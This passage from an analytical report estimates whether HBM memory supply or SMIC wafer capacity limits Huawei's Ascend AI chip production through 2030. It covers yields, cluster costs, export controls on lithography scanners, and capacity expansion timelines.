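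Yield on N+3 is the hardest of these conditions to judge. TechInsights expects it to be low on large dies, which supports the last column of the table. McGuire suggests that the 950 may perform worse than the 910C because SMIC is struggling to make powerful chips at scale. But smaller dies would make sense even if SMIC were doing fairly well.

On balance, memory limits production of Huawei's most capable chips more than SMIC's capacity does in 2026, and probably in 2027. McGuire's generous scenario of 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027 would be implausible without HBM, but it would take only about 11,300 wafer starts a month in the central case, well within the middle estimate of Huawei's share of SMIC's capacity. For Chinese designers as a group, and for chips that use ordinary DRAM, SMIC's capacity may already be the limit.

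Epoch AI expects Huawei's main disadvantage to start shifting from memory supply to chip performance by 2028. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold. SMIC's next process should raise density by only about 20%, so most further gains in Huawei's chip performance must come from putting more silicon in each package, which requires more wafers.

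In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. It calculates that Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100e a year. At the 950's compute per wafer, the logic dies would require 65,000 to 97,000 wafers a month. The upper figure is nearly all of China's 100,000-wafer goal. A denser process would reduce the number of wafers needed by about a sixth. With that much memory, SMIC's capacity could easily limit production more than the memory supply does, and Huawei would still produce only 52–78% as much compute as Nvidia did in 2026.

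### What spending without regard to cost changes

Compute wafers are a small part of the cost of an AI cluster. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Huawei's Horinger campus at $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e. At the same cost per H100e, target B would cost about $79 billion. At an assumed SMIC price of $10,000 per wafer, its compute wafers would cost about $680 million in the central case and $1.05 billion in the low case. The lower yields in the low case would add less than 0.5% to the cost of the cluster.

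A buyer who can afford the cluster can therefore afford low yields, as long as SMIC has enough capacity. With 19,000 wspm for a year, Huawei could supply target B at a die yield of 23% on the 950, compared with 38% in the low case. If SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity was 35,000 wspm and the government gave all of it to Ascends and their supporting chips, a yield of about 12% would be enough. TechInsights may be right that N+3 isn't commercially viable for data-centre chips, but that wouldn't stop China from building one very large cluster with it.

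When HBM supply is the limit, raising packaging yield from 75% to 90% increases accelerator output by 20%, because packaging failures waste HBM. Doubling die yield would not increase it, since low die yield wastes no HBM. If Huawei is insensitive to cost, it should therefore spend on packaging first and accept poor die yields, even though die yield matters more when HBM is plentiful.

Money is less effective against the memory shortage itself. A subsidy could make HBM worth producing for CXMT even at a poor yield, but CXMT would still need time to convert its lines and turn new wafers into stacks.

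A subsidy can't add wafer starts to a fab that is already full, so SMIC would have to take them from other products or install more machines. Displacing all of Huawei's phone processors would free about 9,000 wspm, a little more than target B needs in the central case. That would seriously hurt Huawei's phone business but wouldn't require any new scanners. Target C can't be met this way because it needs several times SMIC's total capacity.

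Buying more machines depends on export controls as well as price. Patel and colleagues say Chinese firms have ordered years' worth of equipment in the gap between new American controls and matching rules in Japan and the Netherlands, which sometimes follow six months later and sometimes never. Suppliers charge more for rushed orders, so paying more does buy capacity here. Firms can't use this gap to buy machines that Japan or the Netherlands already restricts. Tom's Hardware lists ASML's NXT:2000i scanner as restricted for all of China and the older NXT:1980Di as restricted for SMIC, though Patel and colleagues say certain SMIC sites can receive NXT:1980 machines.

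Tom's Hardware expects that perfecting fourfold patterning and reaching decent yields will take years, even with enough scanners. It doubts that making AI hardware "regardless of yields and cost" will succeed while fab capacity and HBM supply are so uncertain. An executive at one of SMIC's foreign equipment suppliers told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chipmakers would find it hard to expand very quickly under the restrictions. Domestic scanners could eventually remove this obstacle, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to make the most advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

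SMIC would have to add about 128,000 wspm to grow from 35,000 to the 163,000 that target C requires in the central case. It expected to add roughly 40,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026 across all its processes. At that pace, the expansion would take more than three years even if all the new capacity went to 7 nm-class chips, and the first full year of output at that level would begin another five to seven months later.
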